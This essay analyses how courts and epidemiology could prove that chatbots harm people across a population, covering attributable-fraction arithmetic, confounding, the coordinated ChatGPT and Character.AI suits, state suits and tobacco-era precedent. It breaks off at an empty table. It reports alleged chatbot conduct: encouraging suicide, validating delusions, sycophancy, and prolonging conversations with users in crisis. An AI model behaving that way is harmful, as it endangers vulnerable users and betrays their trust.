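# Proving that chatbots cause harm across a population: what tobacco, lead paint and opioid law allows and what conversation logs can show

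## What must be proved, and why a population is different from a person

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The best-known ones run on large language models, which generate text after training on very large amounts of human writing. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, put ChatGPT alone at 700 million users a week. Many of those people use it for help with work or study, and some for company or comfort. Some users and families have sued chatbot makers, alleging that chatbots encouraged suicide, reinforced delusions or fostered dependency, meaning use that a person cannot easily reduce and that displaces other parts of life.

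These suits depend on proving causation. American courts have long experience deciding whether one event injured one person, but they have much more difficulty with a product that slightly raises the risk of a common injury across a very large number of people. Some of the harms attributed to chatbots may be of this kind.

In an invented example, ten million people use a product and 6,000 of them suffer a certain injury within a year. Without the product, 5,000 of them would have. Suppose nobody disputes either figure and the product never prevents the injury. Then 1,000 people have an injury they would otherwise have escaped. Nothing about the injuries shows which 1,000 these are, so each of the 6,000 has a one in six chance of being among them. All 6,000 would therefore lose if each sued alone and had to show that the product probably caused the injury.

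Judge Jack Weinstein worked through the same difficulty in *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* (1984), a federal case in New York in which Vietnam veterans blamed a military herbicide for their illnesses. He imagined ten manufacturers and ten million exposed people, among whom doctors would expect 1,000 cancers but find 1,100. The chance that the product caused any one patient's cancer is about 9%, so no patient can win. Weinstein proposed trying all the claims together and fixing the total at 100 cancers. At $1 million per cancer, the manufacturers would owe $100 million, and each of the 1,100 patients would receive about $90,000. A thousand people would therefore collect money for cancers they would have had anyway, while the 100 real victims would receive only about 9% of their damages. Weinstein answered that otherwise nobody would receive anything, and that the manufacturers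 would at least pay for roughly the harm they did. He was reviewing a settlement, so the scheme was never tested in a contested trial.

### Four questions in one

"Did the product cause the harm?" bundles together four questions, and a plaintiff may be able to answer some of them and not others.

- Can the product cause this kind of harm at all, in the population exposed to it? Lawyers call this general causation.
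- Did it cause the harm of this particular person? This is specific causation.
- Whose product was it? Several companies may sell much the same thing, and the injured person may have used more than one.
- How much harm is due to it? The answer is a total, in cases or in money, and a total needs no names.

In the invented example the answers are yes, nobody can tell, one maker's, and a thousand cases a year.

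Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, helps with some of these far more than with others. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence that American judges consult, explain that the field can establish general causation and measure the size of an excess, but that the cause of one individual's disease lies outside the science. Courts need an answer anyway, and they have built one out of group statistics. (The manual's 2025 edition carries over much of the chapter, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, a lawyer's critical review.)

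For a few diseases, the diagnosis itself identifies the cause. Asbestosis, for example, does not occur without asbestos. Green and colleagues call this a signature disease. Suicide and depression, by contrast, have many causes that long predate chatbots. Dependency on a chatbot resembles a signature injury because it cannot occur without a chatbot, but it does not by itself show that the product left the person worse off. Someone who spends eight hours a day with a chatbot might otherwise have spent seven with a video game.

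### More likely than not

In a civil suit, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. Under the case law cited in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction, a mere possibility is not enough, and the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant if the probabilities are evenly balanced. The rule is all-or-nothing, so a plaintiff whose claim is 51% likely to be true can collect full damages, while one whose claim is 49% likely collects none.

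Weinstein distinguished a weak version of the standard of proof, under which a statistical probability above one half is enough, from a strong version, under which the plaintiff also needs some evidence particular to the case. He preferred the weak version for mass exposures because evidence about an individual is also only probabilistic, and it seldom exists where millions of people had the same exposure. In one respect, chatbot plaintiffs are better off than the veterans in his case, since a transcript may survive. It can show what a chatbot wrote to someone on the night before a suicide attempt, but a court would still have to infer what that person would have done without the conversation.

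Under the but-for test, conduct is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when either of two independent forces would have been enough to cause the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have burned down alone, neither fire is a but-for cause. California juries therefore apply a substantial factor test. A factor is substantial if reasonable people would think it played a part in the harm. Remote or trivial factors do not count, but a substantial factor need not be the only cause. Under a companion instruction for negligence claims, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor remains liable even if something else, such as another person's conduct or an existing condition, was one too. In a chatbot case, that condition might well be depression.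 Except in situations like the two fires, though, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

The substantial factor test mostly doesn't solve the one-in-six problem. A plaintiff can win on a small contribution to the harm, and one decision quoted by the Judicial Council of California holds that "a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor". But the plaintiff must still show that the probability of there having been any contribution is greater than one half.

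### From relative risk to a number of cases

The one-in-six figure comes from a general formula that starts from relative risk (RR), which is the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. In an example from Green and colleagues, 40 of 100 exposed people and 20 of 200 unexposed people fall ill within a year. The rates are 0.4 and 0.1, so RR is 4.

Write r for the unexposed rate. The exposed rate is RR × r, and of this an amount r would have occurred anyway, which leaves an excess of (RR − 1) × r. Divide the excess by the whole exposed rate, and r cancels:

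attributable fraction among the exposed = (RR − 1)/RR

At a relative risk of 4, the fraction is three quarters. At 2 it is one half, which is why some courts look for a relative risk above 2. At 1.2 it is 0.2/1.2, or one sixth.

The same reasoning gives the share of cases in the whole population, including people who never touched the product. Let p be the proportion exposed. The overall rate is then p × RR × r for the exposed plus (1 − p) × r for the rest, which simplifies to r × (1 + p(RR − 1)). The excess is p(RR − 1) × r. Dividing again:

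population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1))

With 40% of people exposed and a relative risk of 1.2, the share of all injuries attributable to exposure is 0.08/1.08, or about 7.4%. Counting injuries gives the same result. If the ten million users live in a country of 25 million, the 15 million non-users have 7,500 injuries at the ordinary rate and the users have 6,000. That is 1,000 more than the users would have at the ordinary rate, or about 7.4% of the country's 13,500 injuries.

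*Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) gives Richard Doll's early estimate that smoking accounted for 83% of lung cancer deaths in England and Wales, based on 11,189 observed deaths and 1,875 expected without smoking. An error of a few percentage points would not have changed the conclusion about cigarettes, but with an attributable fraction of 7.4%, it could account for most of the estimated effect.

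Even a correct relative risk doesn't show how many cases an exposure contributed to. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, point out that "attributable" covers two kinds of case. Excess cases would not have occurred during the period without the exposure. Etiologic cases are all those in which the exposure played a part, including those it only brought forward. They imagine 24 leukemias over twenty years among soldiers exposed to a nuclear test, when 18 would have occurred anyway. The radiation may have produced mutations in six soldiers and done nothing to the others, in which case it contributed to six cases. Or it may have brought every leukemia forward by five years, so that six cases due after the twenty-year mark arrived before it, in which case it contributed to all 24. The usual attributable fraction is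 a quarter either way, and only biological knowledge could show which explanation is right.

The substantial factor test might matter here after all. If one in six users who reach a crisis would have avoided it without the chatbot, and the chatbot had no effect on the other five, most of them have no claim under ordinary rules. If the chatbot hastened the crisis of all six, each may have a claim, at least for the time lost. The relative risk could be 1.2 in either case, so for a product that never protects anyone, (RR − 1)/RR is better read as a minimum for the probability of causation than as the probability itself.

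### Who turns to a chatbot

This arithmetic assumes that the relative risk measures an effect of the product, but it may instead reflect who uses it. Confounding occurs when something else affects both exposure and harm, producing a link between them. With chatbots, the obvious candidate is distress. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had sought emotional support from AI, and describes people with serious problems turning to chatbots for help. Such people have a higher risk of self-harm before they use a chatbot.

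A small imbalance between users and non-users can produce a relative risk of 1.2 even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Suppose distressed people suffer the injury at five times the rate of everyone else, and 17% of users are distressed compared with 10% of non-users. The injury rate would then be 1.68 times the rate for people who aren't distressed among users and 1.4 times that rate among non-users, a ratio of 1.2.

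Reverse causation is a similar problem, in which the harm or its early stage leads to the exposure. A man might start talking to a chatbot because he is lonely, and a survey a month later would find both heavy use and loneliness. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a 2026 review of research on dependence on conversational AI, found that surveys repeatedly link problematic or companionship-oriented use with loneliness, social anxiety and depressive symptoms. Because those surveys measured everything at one moment, they cannot show which came first.

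More reports of harm would not show whether chatbot use raises the risk of harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who linked chatbot use to harm to their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Delusional beliefs, intensive use and chatbots that seemed to validate the beliefs recur in these accounts. They are useful evidence of how chatbot use might cause an injury. But everyone in the sample reported both use and harm, so there is no rate of harm among non-users to compare with, and the relative risk cannot be calculated.

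A bigger sample would not help either. Weinstein used a rough test for chance that takes the square root of the expected number of cases as one standard deviation and counts an excess of more than two standard deviations as significant. With 1,000 cancers expected, the threshold is about 63, so an excess of 100 is significant and an excess of 50 is not. With 5,000 injuries expected, the threshold is about 141, and an excess of 1,000 is well above it. Chance is therefore a minor worry among millions of users, but the imbalance of 17% against 10% would be just as misleading in a sample of a billion. Green and colleagues cite epidemiologists who hesitate to infer causation from observational data when the relative risk is below 2, or even 3, and 1.2 is well below both.

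Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot would break the link between chatbot use and prior distress, but researchers may not knowingly expose people to something they believe is harmful. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that most epidemiology is observational for this reason. The usual substitute is to compare distressed users with distressed non-users, and calm users with calm non-users. This comparison is only as good as the measurements of distress taken before the use began.

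Adjusting the relative risk for users' prior distress does not by itself make the population formula correct. Suppose distress has already raised users' baseline risk by a fifth, and the chatbot raises it by another fifth. The crude relative risk is 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44, and the formula then gives 15%, which is far too high. The adjusted figure of 1.2 gives 7.4% again, which is too low. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is generally right only when there is no confounding. The paper's alternative multiplies (RR − 1)/RR, using the adjusted relative risk, by the share of all *cases* that occur among exposed people. Here users account for 49% of cases, and one sixth of that is 8.2%. This is higher than 7.4% because a 20% increase causes more cases among people who were already at high risk.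 So if vulnerable people are more likely to use chatbots, a defendant can fairly object to the crude comparison, and a plaintiff to a correction that treats users as if their baseline risk were average.

### Compared with what?

Each of these fractions compares what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the product or with a safer version of it. The population formula above uses a counterfactual with no exposure at all. Mansournia and Altman call complete removal often unrealistic and point to a more flexible measure, the generalised impact fraction, for cases where an exposure is only partly removed. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* sets out a general formula in which the counterfactual exposure is a separate input, so the same data give a different answer for each counterfactual chosen.

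For the 6,000 injured users, the choice might work out as follows. The figures are again invented.

| What users would have had instead | Injuries expected | Injuries attributable | Share of the 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, and whatever they did on their own | 5,000 | 1,000 | 17% |
| The same chatbot with one more safeguard | 5,600 | 400 | 7% |
| A web search | 5,900 | 100 | 2% |
| A patient friend | 4,500 | 1,500 | 25% |

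Without a chatbot, some people would search the web, some would call a friend and some would tell nobody, so a comparison with "no chatbot" requires an estimate of how many would do each.

The legal claim narrows the choice of comparison. In California's instruction, "conduct" means the culpable act or the defect, so the comparison is with a world that differs only in lacking that act or defect. The Judicial Council of California cites *Soule v. GM*, in which a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles and the manufacturer offered evidence that the crash would have broken them anyway. The state's supreme court held that the jury should have heard an instruction on this theory. The comparison was with the same crash in a car without the defect, so evidence that she would have been safer not driving would not have helped her. Likewise, a plaintiff who complains that a chatbot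 lacked a safeguard has to show what the safeguard would have changed, which is 400 injuries in the table, not 1,000. A plaintiff who argues that the company should never have offered the product to children has a stronger case for a comparison with no chatbot. The comparison with a friend has no legal use, because no company had a duty to supply one.

The example has so far assumed that the product never protects anyone, which is probably false for chatbots. *Technological folie à deux*, though concerned with harm, mentions users who describe reduced suicidal ideation. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* refers to meta-analyses and large trials suggesting that AI companions may reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. Help and harm may even occur in the same group. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which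 surveyed students three times, perceived support from chatbots at the second round predicted less loneliness at the third. It also predicted more social anxiety later, which in turn predicted more loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found less loneliness among people who used AI for companionship, but more among those users who were emotionally dependent on it. Neither study can establish cause, but they make it risky to assume that the effects are all helpful or all harmful.

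Suppose the chatbot causes 1,600 injuries and prevents 600, which leaves the extra thousand. Gross harm is 1,600 and net harm is 1,000. Relative risk (RR) measures only net harm. If the chatbot caused 1,000 injuries and prevented 1,000 others, RR would be 1 and a flawless study would find no difference, even though the chatbot had injured a thousand people.

A figure for chatbots' effect on a population's health has to subtract the harm they prevent from the harm they cause. If only harm counted, hospitals would appear to be bad for public health. An injured person's own claim, however, does not shrink because the product helped someone else. The net figure can also understate the harm a defect caused. If the maker could have avoided that harm while keeping the benefits, the right comparison is with a chatbot without the defect, whose users suffer 4,400 injuries. The defect then accounts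 for 1,600 injuries, more than the product's net effect.

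## The lawsuits over ChatGPT and Character.AI

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of using it. By December 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco brought by users and families, and nine states had sued it over harm to its users. Each family's suit is about one person. The states sue on behalf of the public, but they could win on many of their claims without proving that anyone was hurt.

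### Suits by users and families

Garcia alleged a defective product, negligence, wrongful death and breaches of Florida's consumer protection law, among other things. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot is a service that produces protected speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats her decision as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to apply product liability to software. The decision did not settle causation, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The case settled before a jury could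 test Garcia's allegations. AI Productivity, a technology website, reports that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits of this kind.

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first suit against OpenAI over a death in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. Seven more suits against the company followed in November. Five of these eight cases concern a death, and the plaintiffs in the other three allege that ChatGPT drove them into delusions. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the eight cases with four later ones as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Under coordination, one judge oversees the exchange of evidence and rules on the legal arguments the cases share, but each plaintiff still has to prove an injury and its cause.

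The group has grown quickly. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, in litigation that might last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Judge Ethan Schulman, who now has the cases, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a defendant. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more complaints. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. The other two are by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are now recovering and allege months of manipulation that ended in psychosis. The figure of 33 suits comes from The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese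 Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), published on 1 December. The two sides were then still disputing whether ChatGPT is legally a product, so a trial is probably some way off.

A federal judge in California has also refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the argument was about a parallel suit in state court. Like the Garcia ruling, the decision left causation undecided.

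### What a private plaintiff has to prove

Most of the coordinated suits combine strict product liability, negligence and, where someone has died, wrongful death. Strict liability makes a company answer for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In California, a design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This is one of the Raines' arguments, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A design can also be defective because its risks outweigh its benefits. Under this second test, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

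OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the company's filings call it a "software based service". Courts have traditionally treated software as a service. If OpenAI wins this point, the families lose strict liability and its advantages. They could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company was careless. Both claims require proof of causation.

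The plaintiffs' petition for coordination lists the features they call defective: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy (agreeing with users and flattering them), prompts that prolong a conversation, and availability at any hour. A jury would have to consider what a user would have done with a ChatGPT that lacked the defect, such as one that forgot each conversation if the defect is memory, or one that argued back if it is sycophancy. The features probably worked together, so a plaintiff can reasonably challenge all of them at once, but the company can then argue that removing them all would leave a different product.

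### Arguing over one death

McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the suit brought by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. They allege that he became mentally ill and killed himself after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT to a model called GPT-4o. At the end of his last conversation with ChatGPT, it told him that he had done well. A jury can read this message and his own in the order they were sent.

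Courts have inferred causation from words without statistical evidence that such words can contribute to a death. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the highest court of Massachusetts upheld a young woman's conviction for involuntary manslaughter because she had told her boyfriend, by phone, to go on with a suicide attempt he had broken off. A jury could reason about a chatbot in the same way, and may well do so where the chatbot directly encouraged suicide. The argument is much weaker where the conversation was merely gloomy, or where the chatbot repeatedly suggested getting help.

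Both sides rely on the transcript in the Raine case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI says Adam told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the crisis came first, it may be a confounder that explains both the conversations and the death. The referrals suggest that the safeguards were working, but also that the system repeatedly detected that he was in danger and continued the conversations.

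A plaintiff who was already ill can still have a claim. Under an old rule, a defendant who injures an unusually vulnerable person owes damages for the whole injury, even if a sturdier person would have been unharmed. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had. If he proves this, his diagnosis is no defence, and OpenAI would have to argue that his illness would have taken the same course without ChatGPT. A jury may find that hard to judge because bipolar disorder can worsen on its own.

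The Habib complaint seems designed to avoid this problem. Tech Justice Law describes Mathias as a healthy boy at the top of his class who had no history of mental health problems, and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations about suffering and death, and that it did not end the conversation when he asked about killing himself. The lack of a psychiatric history only partly rules out mental illness as a rival explanation, because many people who die by suicide have no recorded illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2018 that 54% of people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition.

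OpenAI also pleaded misuse in the Raine case. Its terms of use required minors to have a parent's consent and forbade users from bypassing its safeguards, and OpenAI says Adam broke both rules. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it is hardly extraordinary for teenagers to ignore terms of use. Misuse could still reduce the damages, because a jury may assign part of the fault to the user.

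Plaintiffs in the suicide cases also face the difficulty that the user carried out the final act. Courts long treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation between a careless defendant and a death, and California still starts from this position. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a state appeal court set out the main exceptions. A negligent defendant is liable if the negligence produced a mental condition in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse, but not if the person could understand and control the act. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable even if the person kept that control.

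This may be why the petition attributes all five deaths to "AI-related delusional disorder" as well as to suicidal thoughts. A disorder produced by the chatbot would fit the *Tate* exception. But the families then have to prove both that the chatbot caused the disorder and that the disorder caused the death, and signs of planning can count against the second claim. According to The San Francisco Focal, Mathias Habib scheduled social media posts to appear after his death and recorded a farewell video. A defendant would call this self-control, while the family would argue that he was calm because ChatGPT had already distorted his view of the world.

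Four of the five death cases also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. If the families can show that OpenAI broke this law, the intervening-cause objection becomes much weaker, since suicide is exactly the harm the law exists to prevent. It is hard to show that OpenAI acted deliberately, because software has no obvious intention of its own and OpenAI's managers did not write the messages.

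Hospitals and others with charge of a patient may have a duty to prevent suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California refused to extend that duty to church counsellors who were not therapists and had been advising a suicidal young man. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to those counsellors. The comparison would help it against a claim that ChatGPT failed to call for help, but much less against a claim that it encouraged a user's suicide.

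### When adding to a risk is enough

*Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), a California decision, seems at first to solve the problem of slight risks. It concerned a shipyard worker who had died of lung cancer after years of breathing asbestos from many companies' products. The Supreme Court of California held that a plaintiff need not prove whose fibres started the tumour, which no scientist could determine. The plaintiff must prove exposure to the defendant's asbestos and then show, to a reasonable medical probability, that the exposure was a substantial factor in the *risk* of developing cancer. The court refused to make the companies disprove their own part.

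Applied literally, this test could let every injured user of the invented product win. The product raises its ten million users' risk of injury by a fifth. If a fifth is substantial, all 6,000 injured users can say that the product contributed to their risk. The maker would then pay for six times as many injuries as it caused, whereas under the ordinary rule it would pay for none.

But the *Rutherford* trial had already established that asbestos caused the man's cancer, and the remaining doubt was about which companies' asbestos had done so. In a chatbot case, account records usually identify the company, and the dispute is over whether the conversations contributed to the injury at all. *Rutherford* might help a plaintiff who had spent months sharing the same delusion with two companies' chatbots and could prove that chatbots had made him ill. It does little for someone who used only one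 chatbot and has a one in six chance of having been injured by it.

The court that decided *Rutherford* has also relied on it outside asbestos cases. In *Bockrath v. Aldrich Chemical* (1999), a man with a blood cancer blamed dozens of substances at his workplace, and the court drew on *Rutherford* in requiring him to allege that each had been a substantial factor in his illness. Both cases involved toxic substances that entered the body. To bring conversations under the rule, an expert would need something like the dose evidence that exists for asbestos, such as a measured rise in risk with hours of use. State model jury instructions limit the *Rutherford* wording to asbestos-related cancer, and the plaintiffs concede in their own petition that appellate courts have decided very little about chatbots, so extending the rule to chatbots would be a considerable step for a trial judge.

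### From 33 cases to millions of users

If all 33 plaintiffs won, the verdicts would be good evidence of general causation. They would not show how much harm chatbots cause, because the plaintiffs are people who were injured or lost someone, not a random sample of ChatGPT's users.

The number of suits is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate. According to the petition, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a group that size would have about 9,500 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised the rate by a fifth, there would be about 11,400, and if it lowered the rate by a fifth, about 7,600. At any of these rates, lawyers could find 33 families with a death or a breakdown and a disturbing transcript. Users whom a chatbot talked out of suicide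 have no reason to sue, so their cases never reach a court.

Even the number of verdicts for plaintiffs would not be a reliable minimum for the number of injuries ChatGPT caused, because a plaintiff can win if the probability that it caused the injury is anything above one half. If that probability were 60% in each of the 33 cases, the expected number of injuries caused by ChatGPT would be about 20.

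The suits also probably miss many injuries. A family has to find the conversations, connect them with the death and reach a lawyer willing to take the case. The Habibs heard nothing from investigators for three months while the police had their son's devices, and the lawyers they eventually found were in the United States. Other families may never see what is on the phone. Milder harms are even more likely to go uncounted. Someone who sleeps badly and sees fewer friends because of a chatbot has little to gain from an expensive lawsuit, but such harms could add up to a large total even if each person is only slightly affected. The petition does allege dependency, but as something that leads to delusion or death.

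Lawyers also select which cases to file. Two of the firms in the petition were investigating "dozens" of other potential claimants, and could file those with the clearest transcripts first. All eight cases in the petition concern GPT-4o and harms from April 2025 onwards. That is about what one would expect even if GPT-4o were no worse than its predecessors, because it was ChatGPT's standard model until August 2025 and the lawyers were arguing that the cases were alike enough to share a judge. Comparing models would require knowing how many people used each and how many of them came to harm.

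A judge with many similar cases often tries a few of them first, so that both sides can see what the rest might be worth. Even if the judge picked those cases at random, they would not show how common harm is among all chatbot users, because they would come only from people who had sued.

### Suits by states

A state does not have to show total harm by adding up the claims of individual plaintiffs. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. OpenAI's side briefly moved the case to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a request that Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists as still pending.

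Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but share outside lawyers, and that their complaints contain large identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Kentucky had already brought a chatbot suit under its own consumer law, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* correctly predicted that other states would copy the approach. In response to the October suits, OpenAI said it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

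The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes some claims that need proof of injury and some that do not. It makes ten claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

| Florida's claim | What the state has to show | Is injury part of the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive acts | Statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | No, for penalties or an order to stop |
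| Unfair acts | A practice that breaks the state's standard of fairness | Depends on the definition the court uses |
| Children's data | Collection without the parental consent the law requires | No |
| Negligence and strict liability | Carelessness or a defect that caused harm | Yes |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a right common to the public | Yes, to the public, but nobody need be named |

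Most of the evidence of deception in Florida's complaint could not be used in an injury suit. Florida quotes advertisements that present ChatGPT as a help with health care, car repairs and running a 2,000-acre farm, and objects that they do not mention that it makes mistakes. It contrasts them with an international study that found errors in about 45% of AI chatbots' answers to questions about the news. Florida does not have to show that anyone was injured to use this evidence. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, so the amount at stake depends on whether the court counts violations by advertisement, by viewing or by user. A large penalty would therefore show that OpenAI had misled many people, but not that it had harmed them.

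Safety claims are harder to separate from harm. If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, a state can challenge the claim by testing the safeguards. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, ran such a test in October and found that some protections in ChatGPT's version for teenagers do not work as intended. OpenAI can answer that nobody takes "safe" to mean free of all risk. The state may then want evidence that teenagers were hurt, which would again require it to show causation.

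Whether an unfairness claim requires injury depends on the definition the court uses. Florida courts have sometimes accepted that a practice can be unfair because it is immoral or unscrupulous, even without injury. A newer definition, taken from federal law, requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Under this definition, OpenAI could cite the people ChatGPT has helped as a benefit, and the court would come close to deciding whether ChatGPT does net harm.

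The courts in two other government suits will not have to estimate the harm that ordinary conversations do to users. British Columbia's suit is about one shooting, and the suit California filed in November 2026 is about cyber incidents. Edelson (2026), the Raines' law firm, describes private complaints over a shooting in Canada, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to alert the police about one identified user. The causal question there is instead whether a warning would have stopped that user.

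Of these claims, public nuisance is the closest to a claim about harm across a population. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Florida asks the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in the state a nuisance. In the complaint, it also seeks abatement of the nuisance. Florida alleges in the opening paragraphs that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people into suicide, weakened users' critical thinking and addicted children. It says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, tens of thousands of them under 13, but gives no figures for any of the harms. If Florida wants OpenAI to pay to repair the damage, it will probably need an estimate of how many residents ChatGPT has harmed who would not have come to harm otherwise.

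## Cigarettes: from cohort studies to suits by governments and classes

Florida has sued an industry before over harm to its population. In 1995 it sued the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, under a law it had passed in 1994 so that it could prove its case with statistics. Most other states and every Canadian province also sued. In Quebec, two groups of smokers took the companies to trial and won billions of dollars, although none of the smokers testified. All these plaintiffs relied on research that began in London hospitals in the 1940s.

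### How researchers linked smoking to lung cancer

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, looked for the reason with a case-control study, which compares the past of people who have a disease with that of similar people who do not. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and about the same age who was in hospital for something other than cancer.

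Two of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. Since nearly every man smoked, how much they smoked was more informative. Among the smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, about twice the share among those without it.

A case-control study does not measure the rate of a disease, because the researchers decide how many sick people to include. Doll and Hill estimated the risk of lung cancer by assuming that Londoners in general had the same smoking habits as the London patients without lung cancer. On that assumption, which they called speculative, the risk was six times that of non-smokers for people who smoked about three cigarettes a day, 26 times for those who smoked 20, and 65 times for those who smoked 60.

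They then looked for other explanations. Interviewers who suspected cigarettes might have pressed the lung cancer patients harder about their smoking. But some people interviewed as lung cancer patients turned out to have a different illness, and their recorded smoking resembled that of the other patients without lung cancer. The disease could not have caused the habit, because the patients had always started smoking before they had symptoms. Doll and Hill also could not think of a common cause that would make people smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. Reverse causation and a common cause are harder to dismiss with chatbots, since distress can lead to both heavy use and a crisis within the same month.

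The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might give people both a liking for tobacco and a tendency to lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers get nine times as much lung cancer as non-smokers and smoking has nothing to do with it, the real cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody could identify such a cause. A relative risk (RR) of 1.2 is much easier to explain by a common cause, since a modest excess of distressed people among chatbot users is enough to produce it.

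Better evidence came from a cohort study, which records exposure first and then tracks who falls ill. The same two researchers followed British doctors, including more than 34,000 men, according to the Health Foundation's *First UK report linking smoking to cancer*. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) gives annual lung cancer death rates of 0.07 per thousand among non-smokers, 0.57 among those smoking 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24, and 2.27 at 25 or more. The relative risks are 8, 20 and 32. Even among the lightest smokers, the attributable fraction is seven eighths.

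### From an association to a cause

Hill was asking when a doctor may treat an association as a cause. He proposed nine viewpoints from which to examine it.

| Viewpoint | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
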